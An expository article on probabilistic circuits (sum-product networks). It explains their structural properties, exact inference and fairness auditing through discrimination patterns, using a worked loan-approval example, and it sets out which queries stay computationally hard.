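# Probabilistic circuits: exact answers and human readability

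## What a probabilistic circuit is and what reading one would mean

A probabilistic circuit is a model of a joint probability distribution, written as a network of additions and multiplications. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. For a lender's records, the variables might be age band, income, past defaults and final decision. A table of these probabilities doubles in length with each added yes-or-no variable, reaching 1,048,576 rows at twenty such variables. A circuit can compute the probability in any row without storing the table. If the network obeys two rules about which variables the inputs to each addition and multiplication may involve, a single pass through it also gives the exact probability of a partial description, such as "stable income, decision unknown". Sum-product networks are the best-known circuits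 of this kind.

Researchers can learn these networks from data, much as they train neural networks, and the results can be large. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020), the unfinished manuscript that proposed the common name for the family, mentions graphs with millions of connections and parameters. The answers are provably exact, and every node computes a probability. Whether a regulator or a bank's risk officer who must audit such a model can understand it by looking inside depends on which of several things "looking inside" means.

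### Three kinds of node

A circuit is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links that never lead back to their starting point. Observed values enter at the bottom, and a single node at the top, the root, outputs the result. The nodes that feed another node are its children.

An input node, at the bottom of the circuit, holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A single number is enough for a yes-or-no variable, while the node for a continuous variable might hold a bell curve. Given an observed value, the node outputs that value's probability, or its density if the variable is continuous.

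A product node multiplies the outputs of its children. Joint probabilities multiply this way only when the variables are independent, so each product node represents an assumption that, at that point in the network, the variables under one child are independent of those under another.

A sum node outputs a weighted average of its children's outputs, with non-negative weights that normally add up to one. Statisticians call this a mixture. The weights can also be interpreted as the probabilities of a latent variable, which is an unobserved choice among the children.

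The scope of a node is the set of observed variables it depends on. An input node's scope is its own variable, and any other node's scope is the union of its children's scopes. The size of a circuit is its number of links.

A made-up loan circuit with three binary variables shows how the mechanism works. G is the loan applicant's group, S is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, and L is 1 if the lender approved the loan. The circuit's root is a sum node that computes 0.6·P1 + 0.4·P2, where P1 and P2 are product nodes, each with three input nodes of its own.

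| Probability that the variable is 1 | P1 (weight 0.6) | P2 (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| G, group | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| S, stable income | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| L, loan approved | 0.8 | 0.2 |

To find the probability that an applicant belongs to group 1, has a stable income and gets the loan, we work from the bottom of the circuit up. P1 outputs 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, and P2 outputs 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042. The root multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, then adds them to get 0.0864 + 0.0168 = 0.1032. The same steps give the probabilities of the other seven combinations, and all eight add up to 1.

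Income and approval are independent within P1 and within P2, but not in the circuit as a whole. The probability of a stable income is 0.66 and that of approval is 0.56, so if the two were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.37. The circuit gives 0.456. All the correlation in the model comes from the sum node. A stable income makes P1 the more likely component, and approval is common in P1.

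This circuit has nine nodes, eight links and seven free numbers, the same number of free numbers as a table of eight probabilities that must add up to one. With twenty binary variables, a circuit of the same shape needs only 41 numbers, while the table needs 1,048,575. But a circuit of this shape can express only mixtures of two independent profiles, so learned circuits stack many layers of sums and products.

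### Smooth and decomposable circuits

Suppose the auditor knows an applicant's group and income (G=1, S=1) but not the lender's decision. The probability of this partial description is the sum of two rows of the table, 0.1032 with approval and 0.0888 without, which is 0.192. Adding rows is easy with one unknown variable, but with thirty binary unknowns there are more than a billion rows to add.

The circuit allows a shortcut. Write out the sum over the two values of L and collect what does not depend on L:

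0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2) + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.108 + 0.084 = 0.192

Each bracket equals 1 because each input node for L holds a complete distribution. So the auditor can set both of those input nodes to 1 and run the circuit as before. This replaces the sum over whole combinations at the root with trivial sums at the input nodes.

Two algebraic identities let the sum over unknown values move down through the graph. At a sum node, the total of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the totals, so the sum can be computed separately for each child. At a product node, the total splits into a product of two totals, one for each child, provided the children share no unknowns. When the graph breaks the rules, the shortcut still returns a number, but it is generally wrong.

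The rule for sum nodes is smoothness, which requires all children of each sum node to have the same scope. The root of the loan circuit satisfies this, since P1 and P2 both range over G, S and L. A sum node that averaged an input node for S and an input node for L with equal weights would not. Its values over the four combinations of S and L add up to 2, but with both input nodes set to 1 the circuit returns 1. The two totals differ because the child that depends only on S should be counted once for each value of L, but it has no input node for L.

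Product nodes have to be decomposable, which means that their children's scopes do not overlap. P1 passes, with one child each for G, S and L. For a failure, Choi and Darwiche (2017), in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, offer a product in which the variable A appears on both sides:

(a + 2a′)(3ab + 4ab′ + 5a′b + 6a′b′)

Here a is 1 if the observation allows A=1 and 0 if not, a′ does the same for A=0, and b and b′ do the same for B. On the four full combinations the formula gives 3, 4, 10 and 12, which are unnormalised weights that add up to 29. When both variables are left open, every letter is 1 and the formula returns 3 × 18 = 54. The extra 25 comes from terms that include both A=1 and A=0. Those with A=1 in the left bracket and A=0 in the right one add 5 + 6 = 11, and those with the reverse add 2 × (3 + 4) = 14.

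Choi and Darwiche prove that any smooth and decomposable circuit that is right on full combinations is also right on all partial ones. Choi and colleagues prove a converse, that a graph must be smooth and decomposable to answer all such queries correctly whatever numbers are on it. A graph that is neither can still be correct with particular numbers. Over discrete variables, a decomposable circuit can be made smooth by multiplying in an extra node wherever a variable is missing. The node outputs 1 for every value of that variable, and the circuit grows at most quadratically. There is no way to make a circuit decomposable with comparably little growth, and decomposability accounts for most of the restriction on what a small circuit can express.

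### Deterministic and structured-decomposable circuits

A circuit needs no further properties to compute exact marginals, which are the probabilities of partial descriptions. Harder questions require additional properties, two of which come up often in the literature.

A circuit is deterministic if, for any full input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. The loan circuit is not deterministic, because for the applicant with G=1, S=1 and L=1, P1 gave 0.144 and P2 gave 0.042. A sum node over the same variables would be deterministic if one child included an input node that is 1 for group 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other child included the reverse. Every applicant would then fall under exactly one child, and a reader could tell which one from the application form. Determinism matters for tasks such as finding the most probable combination of values.

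A circuit is structured-decomposable if every product node splits its scope as one shared vtree prescribes. A vtree is a binary tree whose leaves are the variables, and it fixes in advance how any set of them may divide. Because the tree is binary, the three-way products of the loan circuit first have to be rewritten as nested pairs. If both P1 and P2 multiply S by L and then multiply the result by G, the circuit follows a single vtree. If P1 does that while P2 multiplies G by S and then the result by L, each product node is still decomposable, but no single vtree fits. Both versions output the same eight probabilities, so structured decomposability depends on how the circuit is arranged, not on the distribution it represents. The property is useful in calculations that involve two circuits, where sub-circuits have to match up. Choi and colleagues list it among their conditions for computing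 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Terminology varies between papers. The survey *Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020) uses "complete" for smooth and "selective" for deterministic.

### Where circuits came from

Circuits grew out of a difficulty with probabilistic graphical models, which had long been the standard way to write down a large distribution compactly. In a Bayesian network, the most familiar kind, each node is a variable, with arrows coming from the variables it directly depends on and a small table giving its probabilities for each setting of those parents. The probability of a full set of values is easy to compute by multiplying one entry from each table. But when only some values are specified, the definition calls for a sum over every possible setting of the remaining variables. With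 forty binary variables and three observed, that sum has 2³⁷ terms, about 137 billion.

Cleverer algorithms rearrange that sum but do not remove the growth. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes such models as ones that can be easy to represent but "hard to run", because the computation required grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. In the worst case the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

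Darwiche (2003), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, wrote the whole distribution as a polynomial with one term per full combination of values. For the loan example it would have eight terms, and the term for an approved applicant of group 1 with a stable income would be 0.1032·g·s·l, where each letter is 1 if the evidence allows that value and 0 otherwise. Setting the letters for both values of a variable to 1 sums that variable out. The polynomial is exponentially long, but one can often factor it, as ab + ac factors into a(b + c), and the factored form is an arithmetic circuit. Each query then takes time linear in the circuit's size. Translating a model once, however long that takes, so that later queries are fast is known as knowledge compilation.

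París and colleagues note that a circuit compiled from a Bayesian network may still need exponentially many links. The circuit stays smaller when the network has context-specific independence, because two branches can then share one sub-circuit. In this kind of independence, two variables are independent only when others take certain values.

In 2008, Daniel Lowd and Pedro Domingos learned arithmetic circuits directly from data instead of compiling them from an existing model, as earlier work had done. Poon and Domingos made a general case for this approach in *Sum-Product Networks* (2011). They argued that the obstacle in graphical models is the partition function, the sum over all combinations of variable values that turns raw scores into probabilities. Inference in a graphical model amounts to searching for a way to rearrange that sum so that it can be computed efficiently, so they proposed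 learning a model that is already in that form. They acknowledged that many distributions have no circuit of reasonable size, so whether circuits suffice for real problems is an empirical question.

Their networks also did without determinism, which Darwiche's circuits had assumed. Choi and Darwiche later showed that some distributions have exponentially smaller circuits without determinism, while computing marginals still takes time linear in the circuit's size. Dropping determinism is less obviously good for someone who wants to read the circuit. In a deterministic circuit, a full record settles which child of a sum node applies, whereas in the sum-product networks that people learn from data, several children typically apply at once, each in some proportion.

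### What "inspectable" can mean

Calling a circuit inspectable can mean that it gives exact answers to questions about the distribution it encodes, that a person can follow the calculation from the input nodes to the root, or that someone can say what each part of the network stands for. The loan circuit does well on the first two and tolerably on the third. This makes it a slightly misleading example, because large circuits can have some of these properties without the others.

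A circuit gives exact answers however large it grows. The auditor sets the input nodes, runs the circuit and reads the root, which takes a computer only a moment longer with a few million links. Peharz points out that a neural classifier trained to predict a label from some features cannot then predict one feature from the others without the label, whereas a circuit can do both because it models all the variables jointly. An auditor could ask whether approval rates differ between groups even if nobody had thought of that question during training. But none of this requires the auditor to examine the nodes in between, and Choi and colleagues introduce probabilistic queries by comparing the model to a black box that one can question. The answers are also exact only with respect to the model's own distribution, and the real applicants may be distributed differently.

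Following the calculation is a separate demand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and he divides transparency into three properties. The relevant one here is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan circuit takes six multiplications, four inside the products and two by the weights, and one addition. At one link per second, a circuit with a million links would take more than eleven days without sleep to produce one probability. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human patience varies by a few orders of magnitude at most. He therefore argues that even linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since any of them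 can be too large for a person to step through in reasonable time.

A single prediction is usually easier to follow in a decision tree than in a circuit. Lipton observes that even a tree with very many nodes uses only the path from the root to a leaf for any one prediction, so a reader can follow a case without understanding the whole model. Evaluating a circuit means visiting every node. Determinism partly restores the tree's advantage, because on a full record each sum node has at most one child with a nonzero value, and the output is a product along a single thin sub-circuit. When some values are unknown, which is when circuits are most useful, several children can be nonzero again.

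Lipton's algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. There is no such guarantee for circuits in general, because the likelihood, the score that training is meant to raise, is not a concave function of the parameters, so two runs on the same data may settle on different weights. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that one can inspect the mathematical steps from input to output. Any circuit meets this newer definition, although most learned circuits would fail Lipton's, so an auditor learns very little from a claim that circuits are "algorithmically transparent" without knowing which definition is meant.

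Lipton calls his remaining property decomposability, but the circuit literature uses the word differently. He means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In the circuit literature, decomposability means only that the children of a product node share no variables, which a short program can check without knowing what the variables represent. Neither property implies the other. A circuit over five hundred anonymised columns can be decomposable in the circuit sense, but it fails Lipton's test because he requires the inputs themselves to make sense. Conversely, each table in a Bayesian network for medical diagnosis has a plain meaning, such as the probability of a symptom given a disease. But the product of those tables is not decomposable in the circuit sense, because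 the disease appears in several of them, and running it as a circuit will give wrong marginals.

The input nodes of a circuit are as easy to explain as the variables they describe. A product node can also be put into words, though the resulting claim may not be plausible. For example, P1 means that, among the cases it covers, income gives no further information about approval. In other respects, circuits start out harder to interpret than the graphical models they replaced. Every node in a Bayesian network is a named variable, and the missing arrows show which variables are independent of each other, whereas every node in a circuit is a probability function, a step in calculating a number. París and colleagues concede that independencies are harder to read in a circuit.

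The sum nodes are the difficult part to interpret. Among the applicants P1 describes, 80 per cent are outside group 1, 90 per cent have a stable income and 80 per cent get the loan. A reader will want to label these applicants, perhaps as "secure", and those under P2 as "insecure". The labels fit the numbers fairly well, but the calculation doesn't use them, so the circuit would still return 0.1032 if they were wrong.

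## Asking exact questions: marginals, conditionals and fairness gaps

An auditor can put a great many questions to a circuit without deciding whether P1 describes "secure" applicants or anything else.

### One pass up, one pass down

One upward pass, with the input nodes of the ignored variables set to 1, gives the probability of a partial description. A conditional probability is one such value divided by another. To find the chance of approval in group 1, the auditor divides P(G=1, L=1) by P(G=1), which takes two passes however many variables the circuit has.

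The observation can also be a range. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, state the general rule that integrating the whole circuit over a set of values for each variable reduces to integrating each input node over its own set. An input node for income can therefore output the probability of an income between 20,000 and 30,000, and the sums and products above it are computed as before. The condition has to apply to each variable separately. "Income under 30,000 and age over 60" qualifies, but "rent above half of income" does not, because the range of rents depends on income.

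Averages need only a change at the input nodes. Suppose P1 and P2 each had a fourth input node, for income in pounds, with means of 40,000 and 25,000. To get the average income in group 1, the auditor has these nodes output their means instead of probabilities and divides by P(G=1):

(0.6 × 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 25,000) / 0.40 = 29,500

The same calculation gives 37,000 for group 0. For a variance, the input nodes output the mean of the squared income. For a covariance, the input nodes of both variables output their means, and the auditor subtracts the product of the two overall means from the circuit's output. The mean of a yes-or-no variable is the probability of a 1, so the covariance of stable income and approval is 0.456 − 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.0864.

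A pass up the circuit followed by a pass down gives the probability of every description that differs from the observed one in a single variable. The method uses a polynomial form of the distribution, introduced by Darwiche, with a letter for each value of each variable. Let g be the letter for G=1 and g′ the letter for G=0. No term contains two letters for the same variable, so with everything else fixed the polynomial has the form g·A + g′·B, where A is the probability of the description with G=1 and B is its probability with G=0. The downward pass computes the derivative with respect to g′, which is B even when the observation has set g′ to 0.

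To get these derivatives, the computer starts with 1 at the root and works down. A sum node passes each child its own derivative times the weight on that link. A product node passes each child its own derivative times the outputs of all the other children. A node with several parents adds up what it receives. Each link carries one number up and one number down, so the computing time for both passes together is still proportional to the circuit's size. This is backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used to train neural networks. Peharz and colleagues note that the approach extends to continuous variables.

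For the applicant with G=1 and S=1 whose decision is unknown, the upward pass gives 0.192. In the downward pass, P1 receives 0.6 and P2 receives 0.4. The input node for G under P1 receives 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54, and the one under P2 receives 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.12. Those nodes assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to G=0, so P(G=0, S=1) = 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.468. The other input nodes supply the rest of the table.

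| Variable to change | Probability with it set to 1 | Probability with it set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| G (S=1, L unknown) | 0.192 | 0.468 |
| S (G=1, L unknown) | 0.192 | 0.208 |
| L (G=1, S=1) | 0.1032 | 0.0888 |

Adding the two entries in a row removes the evidence on that variable. The first row sums to 0.66, the probability of a stable income, and the second to 0.40, the probability of group 1. Dividing each entry in the bottom row by 0.192 gives the chances of approval and refusal for this applicant. We can use these numbers to compare different kinds of applicant, but not to predict what would happen if one applicant's group changed, which is a causal question.

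The downward pass also gives derivatives with respect to the weights, so an auditor can check how sensitive a finding is to them. Darwiche worked out how far a parameter of a Bayesian network has to move before the less probable of two hypotheses becomes the more probable. In the loan circuit, the approval rate for group 1 is below one half. If w is the root's weight on P1, now 0.6, that rate is (0.14 + 0.02w) / (0.7 − 0.5w). It reaches one half only when w is about 0.78, so it would take a large error in the weight to overturn the finding.

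Computers round numbers, so "exact" means that the method itself involves no approximation. Darwiche bounds the accumulated rounding error by a machine-dependent constant times the sum of each internal node's value multiplied by its derivative. For the applicant above, that sum is 0.384, and the constant for double-precision arithmetic is around 10⁻¹⁶.

### An audit of the loan circuit

The auditor can use these tools to compare the two groups. The circuit gives P(G=1) = 0.40 and P(G=1, L=1) = 0.152, so the approval rate in group 1 is 0.152 / 0.40 = 0.38. In group 0 it is 0.408 / 0.60 = 0.68, a gap of 30 percentage points.

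The lender might reply that group 1 has fewer stable incomes. Among applicants with a stable income, the rates are 0.1032 / 0.192 = 0.5375 for group 1 and 0.3528 / 0.468, or about 0.754, for group 0. The gap narrows to about 22 points. Among applicants without a stable income, the rates are about 0.235 and 0.418, a gap of 18 points.

Like the correlation between income and approval, this gap comes entirely from the sum node. A member of group 1 falls under P1, where approval is common, with probability 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, and a member of group 0 with probability 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. These two divisions at the root are enough to show that approval depends on group in this model, which a reader who checked the product nodes one at a time might miss.

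### Discrimination patterns

Comparing approval rates between groups tests statistical parity, the requirement that the decision be independent of the sensitive attribute. But a circuit can also score an applicant who has left half of the form blank, and it may treat the groups differently for some combinations of blanks and not for others. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, proposed a definition that covers all of them. Let d be the favourable decision, x the values of one or more sensitive attributes that an applicant discloses, and y whatever else the lender already knows, possibly including other sensitive attributes. The score of the pair is

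Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)

If the size of this difference exceeds a threshold δ, x and y form a discrimination pattern. A model with no such pattern is δ-fair.

The definition treats the model's outputs as the decisions. The auditor's exact answers are facts about the lender's scores if the lender uses the circuit to score applicants. If the circuit only summarises loan officers' decisions, the accuracy of the answers depends on how well the circuit fits those decisions.

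With G as the only sensitive attribute, the loan circuit has six possible patterns.

| Already known | Approval before disclosure | Score for disclosing G=1 | Score for disclosing G=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.560 | −0.180 | +0.120 |
| S=1 | 0.691 | −0.153 | +0.063 |
| S=0 | 0.306 | −0.071 | +0.112 |

For an applicant with a stable income, disclosing membership of group 1 lowers the chance of approval from 0.6909 to 0.5375. The circuit has four patterns at a threshold of 0.1 and none at 0.2, so it is δ-fair at 0.2 even though the two groups' overall approval rates are 30 points apart. This is possible because the score compares the chance of approval with and without disclosure, rather than between groups. The rate without disclosure is an average over both groups, so the gap between them is split into two scores, and the smaller group has the larger score. An auditor who uses a threshold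 from a rule about gaps between groups will therefore be too lenient.

In the loan circuit, the worst score occurs when nothing else is known, so a check of statistical parity would have found it. But the worst score can also occur when some other features are known, as in a small example from Choi and colleagues with one sensitive attribute and two other features. The largest score is 0.109 when the lender knows neither of the other features, 0.225 when it knows one, and 0.167 when it knows both. At a threshold of 0.2, the model fails only when the lender knows exactly one.

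This leaves the auditor with many cases to check. With 20 binary features that may each be 0, 1 or blank, there are 3²⁰ partial descriptions, or about 3.5 billion. There are even more possible patterns, because a sensitive value can be newly disclosed or already known. Four sensitive and sixteen other binary features allow 5⁴ × 3¹⁶ − 3²⁰ patterns, or about 23 billion. This matches the figure reported for German, a dataset of 1,000 credit records with this split of features. Checking each pattern takes only a few passes through the circuit, but someone has to choose the right pattern or find a way to cover them all.

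### Searching for patterns

Choi and colleagues search the possible patterns by branch and bound. Their program builds a pattern one feature at a time, each time computing an upper bound on the score that adding more features could reach. If the bound is below the threshold, the program abandons that branch. They worked with naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that the features are independent once the decision is known. Under that assumption, the program can pick the most favourable value of each feature separately, which makes the bound quick to compute.

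Finding the worst pattern in the German dataset meant visiting about 1,700 candidates, or roughly 7 in every 100 million. In Adult, which contains census records for predicting income, it meant visiting roughly one in 4,000. In COMPAS, which contains 48,834 criminal-justice records for predicting reoffending, it meant visiting 0.8 per cent of 15,000 candidates.

The worst pattern in COMPAS, with a score of 0.42, concerned white, married women over 30 who were on probation and in the pretrial category. They make up 0.02 per cent of the model's population, equivalent to about ten people in the dataset. A second ranking therefore orders patterns by how much the distribution would have to change to remove them, which favours common patterns. Its top pattern is being married and over 30, with nothing else known. This pattern scores only 0.19 but covers 3.33 per cent of the population.

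Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, extended the search to circuits. To compute their ceiling, they take the highest approval probability that any additional features could produce with the sensitive value disclosed and subtract the lowest they could produce without it. They then subtract the highest without it from the lowest with it, and keep whichever difference is larger in absolute value. Different features may produce the two extremes, so the ceiling can be far too high. For the loan circuit, starting from G=1 with income not yet added, the ceiling is |0.235 − 0.691| = 0.456, but adding income produces a score of at most 0.153.

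Finding the extremes also requires more structure in the circuit than computing exact marginals does. A partial description's approval probability is an average over its completions, so the extremes always occur on complete records. For a complete record, maximising the chance of approval is equivalent to maximising the ratio of the record's probability among approved applicants to its probability among refused ones. The algorithm traverses the two corresponding sub-circuits together. At a pair of product nodes it multiplies the best ratios of their children, and at a pair of sum nodes it keeps the best ratio over all pairs of children. The sum step is correct only if the circuit is deterministic, because a sum with one non-zero term equals its largest term. Paired product nodes must also split their scopes in the same way, which structured decomposability guarantees, and the circuit must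 branch on the decision at the top. The time to compute each ceiling can grow with the square of the circuit's size.

The loan circuit is not deterministic, so this method does not apply to it. Its scores are still exact, and it has only six patterns, so an auditor can check each one without a search. For a large non-deterministic circuit, an auditor could compute the score of any pattern but would need another method, or full enumeration, to certify that no pattern is discriminatory.

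The gains over enumeration were modest. On COMPAS, the search for the worst pattern visited a little over a third of the candidates and took 24.4 seconds instead of 40.2. On Adult, it visited about three quarters of them, compared with one in 4,000 for naive Bayes on the same number of features. Ranking patterns by the change needed to remove them did better on Adult, by a factor of up to 24. The circuits were tiny, with 89 nodes for COMPAS, 119 for a second income dataset and 291 for Adult. Enumerating about 15,000 patterns on COMPAS took 40 seconds, so 23 billion would take around two years at that rate, even with only 89 nodes. The word "certifying" in the title is accurate, but the experiments do not show that certification is practical for circuits with millions of nodes.

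An auditor who only wants evidence of unfairness can use a random search, although it cannot certify that unfair patterns are absent. Selvam and colleagues also tried a random search that adds one feature at a time, preferring additions with high scores, and records every pattern it visits. In ten minutes on the Adult dataset, it found 113,763 patterns with scores above 0.05, while the exact search found 37,167. Its highest score was 0.687, compared with 0.673 for the exact search, so the exact search had not reached the worst case when time ran out.

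A hundred thousand patterns are too many to read, so Selvam and colleagues offer several ways to summarise them. A minimal pattern remains a pattern whatever other features the applicant adds, but no shorter version of it is one. In the loan circuit at a threshold of 0.05, disclosing G=1 and disclosing G=0, with nothing else known, are both minimal and account for all six patterns. One COMPAS model had 1,164 patterns above 0.1 but only one minimal pattern, which was being unmarried with a low-to-medium supervision level. It accounted for 512 of the others. Another summary keeps only the patterns that no other pattern beats on both score and probability, which reduced the 1,164 to 28.

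Their most useful result for an auditor is that a circuit can pass the usual fairness tests and still contain unfair patterns. They altered the COMPAS data with a published repair method that weakens the link between sensitive attributes and the other features, then learned new circuits. At one repair setting, the gap in statistical parity fell from 0.183 to 0.016, and a measure of equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, fell to zero. The circuit still had 488 patterns with scores above 0.05. At a slightly stronger setting, the highest score was 0.225.

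Such patterns overlap heavily, so they are easier to remove than to list. In the naive Bayes work, Choi and colleagues alternated between finding the worst remaining pattern and relearning the parameters under a constraint that forbade it. Three such constraints eliminated all 2,695 patterns above 0.1 in their COMPAS model, with a small loss in likelihood.

### A hidden fair decision

After patterns are removed, the model still predicts the recorded decisions, but with a limit on how much sensitive attributes can affect its predictions. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) instead treats the recorded decision as a distorted copy of a fair one that nobody observed. Its circuit adds a latent variable for the fair decision, which is independent of group by construction. The recorded decision depends on the fair decision and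 the group, and is independent of all other features given those two. Future applicants receive the fair decision that the circuit infers for them.

On the COMPAS and Adult data, this model had a smaller gap between groups than the three other probabilistic models in the comparison. The German dataset was too small to separate the methods. A further test used artificial data, because real records contain no fair labels. In this data, half of each group deserved a positive decision, but a biased process then changed the labels so that 45 per cent of the minority and 65 per cent of the majority were positive. The circuit's accuracy in recovering the fair labels was, on average, about 0.17 higher than that of logistic regression under a fairness constraint. This result is encouraging, but the artificial data came from a circuit with the same independence structure that the method assumes.

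A model of this kind assumes, rather than learns from the data, that the groups deserve equal approval rates. Applied to the loan records, it would therefore attribute the whole difference between 38 and 68 per cent to distorted labels. An auditor who receives such a circuit will find exact parity in the fair decision because of this assumption, and should ask what justifies the assumption.

### Exact values and sampled ones

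Neural generative models can also represent joint distributions, but Peharz points out that inference in them is generally hard. The usual substitute for exact inference is to draw artificial applicants from the model, keep those who match the description and count the approvals.

This works well for common descriptions. About 19 per cent of the loan circuit's applicants have G=1 and S=1. To estimate their approval rate to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, the auditor needs roughly 9,550 matching applicants, or about 50,000 draws, which a computer can generate quickly. But the worst COMPAS pattern in the naive Bayes model covers only 0.02 per cent of the population, so the same precision could take 48 million draws. Some neural models can avoid discarding most of the draws by conditioning directly on certain variables, but they usually can't do this for every subset of variables.

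The noise causes more trouble when an auditor searches for the largest gap. If the auditor estimates 10,000 approval rates with the precision above, about 500 will be off by more than a point, and the search will tend to pick those out. In a circuit, two scores differ only because the model treats the cases differently. Choi and colleagues, in their work on latent fair decisions, rejected generative adversarial networks, a kind of neural generative model, because their fairness guarantees no longer hold when inference is approximate. A neural model that fits the applicants much better could still give answers closer to the truth, even with the noise.

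Sampling cannot certify a result for every description, however many draws are taken. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 complete combinations, so a million draws average about one per combination and miss many combinations entirely.

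## Recognising the questions that stay hard

One pass through a circuit gives the exact probability of any combination of values, but it does not find the most probable combination among a million. Many audit questions require such a search. An auditor may ask which complete application has the highest chance of approval, or which profile is most common among refused applicants. The circuit determines both answers, but computing them can take too long to be practical. The circuit may not even determine what would happen if applicants' circumstances changed.

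### Which properties each question needs

*A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, by Vergari, Choi and colleagues, shows which properties make many calculations tractable and how hard those calculations become without them. It describes the difficulty using standard complexity classes. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The coNP-hard problems are the counterpart, where the difficulty lies in showing that no solution exists, and the #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting solutions. The atlas covers marginals, entropy and products, but not maximisation or causal effects, whose conditions come from other results and from combining the atlas's rules.

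| Question | Properties that suffice | Worst case without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: the probability of a partial description | Smooth, decomposable | #P-hard |
| MAP or MPE: the most probable complete record | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Marginal MAP: the most probable values of some variables, with others unknown | The same, and still deterministic after summing out the unknowns | NP-hard |
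| Entropy: how unpredictable a record is | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | coNP-hard |
| Product of two circuits | Both smooth and decomposable, splitting shared scopes in the same way | #P-hard |
| Causal effect, by adjustment | A known causal graph, structured decomposability, and determinism after summing out all but the treatment and adjustment variables | NP-hard |

Determinism makes entropy easy to compute. A full record determines which child of a deterministic sum node applies, so the node's entropy is the entropy of that choice plus the weighted average of the children's entropies. At a product node the entropies add up, so one upward pass is enough. The loan circuit is not deterministic, and the same calculation gives 3.11 bits, which is impossible because eight combinations can have an entropy of at most 3 bits. The true figure is 2.69 bits. The calculation gives too high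 a result because it counts uncertainty about the hidden choice between P1 and P2 as uncertainty about the applicant.

Multiplying two circuits lets an auditor compute the probability of a condition that involves several variables, such as "at least two of these three risk flags are set". The auditor writes the condition as a circuit that outputs 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, multiplies that circuit by the model, and sums out every variable. Like the algorithm for bounding discrimination patterns, this one works through both circuits in pairs of nodes, but at two sum nodes it adds up all pairs of children instead of keeping the best. It takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. Computing distances between two circuits uses the same operation.

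### Checking for determinism

An auditor can check smoothness, decomposability and structured decomposability with a short program, because these properties depend only on the scopes of the nodes and, for structured decomposability, on the vtree.

Determinism is harder to check because it depends on the nodes' values, which their scopes don't determine. The program has to show that no record makes two children of a sum node non-zero at once. This is coNP-hard in general, as a construction with two circuits shows. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and gives every appearance of a letter its own variable. The first circuit multiplies one factor per clause, each non-zero exactly when its clause is true. The second multiplies one factor per letter, each non-zero exactly when all the variables for that letter have the same value. Both circuits are decomposable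 because the factors within each share no variables. A record that makes both circuits non-zero is a solution of the formula. A sum node with these two circuits as children is therefore deterministic exactly when the formula has no solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time test for that.

One circuit groups the variables by clause and the other by letter. If the whole circuit follows one vtree, the check becomes easy. For each pair of children, the program multiplies the two and sums out every variable. The result is zero exactly when the two children never overlap.

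Some learning methods make a circuit deterministic by construction, for instance by having each sum node branch on the value of a named variable. An auditor can then confirm determinism by reading the branches. Mei, Jiang and Tu (2017) note in *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* that most algorithms for learning sum-product networks do not guarantee determinism. Converting a finished circuit into a deterministic one is not a general solution, because according to Vergari and colleagues this is NP-hard even for the sum of two deterministic circuits.

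### Replacing sums by maxima

The obvious method for finding the most probable complete record is usually called max-product. Each input node outputs its highest probability, and each sum node outputs its largest weighted child value instead of the total. After one upward pass, the computer goes back down from the root, following the child with the largest weighted value at each sum node and every child at each product node. The most probable values at the input nodes it reaches make up the record. Poon and Domingos used this method on their networks without proving it correct.

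Peharz and colleagues proved that it is correct for deterministic circuits, where each sum equals its largest term. Without determinism the method can fail on a single sum node:

0.4·[X=0] + 0.3·[X=1] + 0.3·[X=1]

Each bracket is an input node that outputs 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Max-product compares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and returns X=0, even though X=1 has probability 0.6. It finds the most probable combination of a value and a child instead of the most probable value. Merging the two identical children would fix this example, but competing children in a learned circuit are usually similar without being identical, so they can't be merged in this way.

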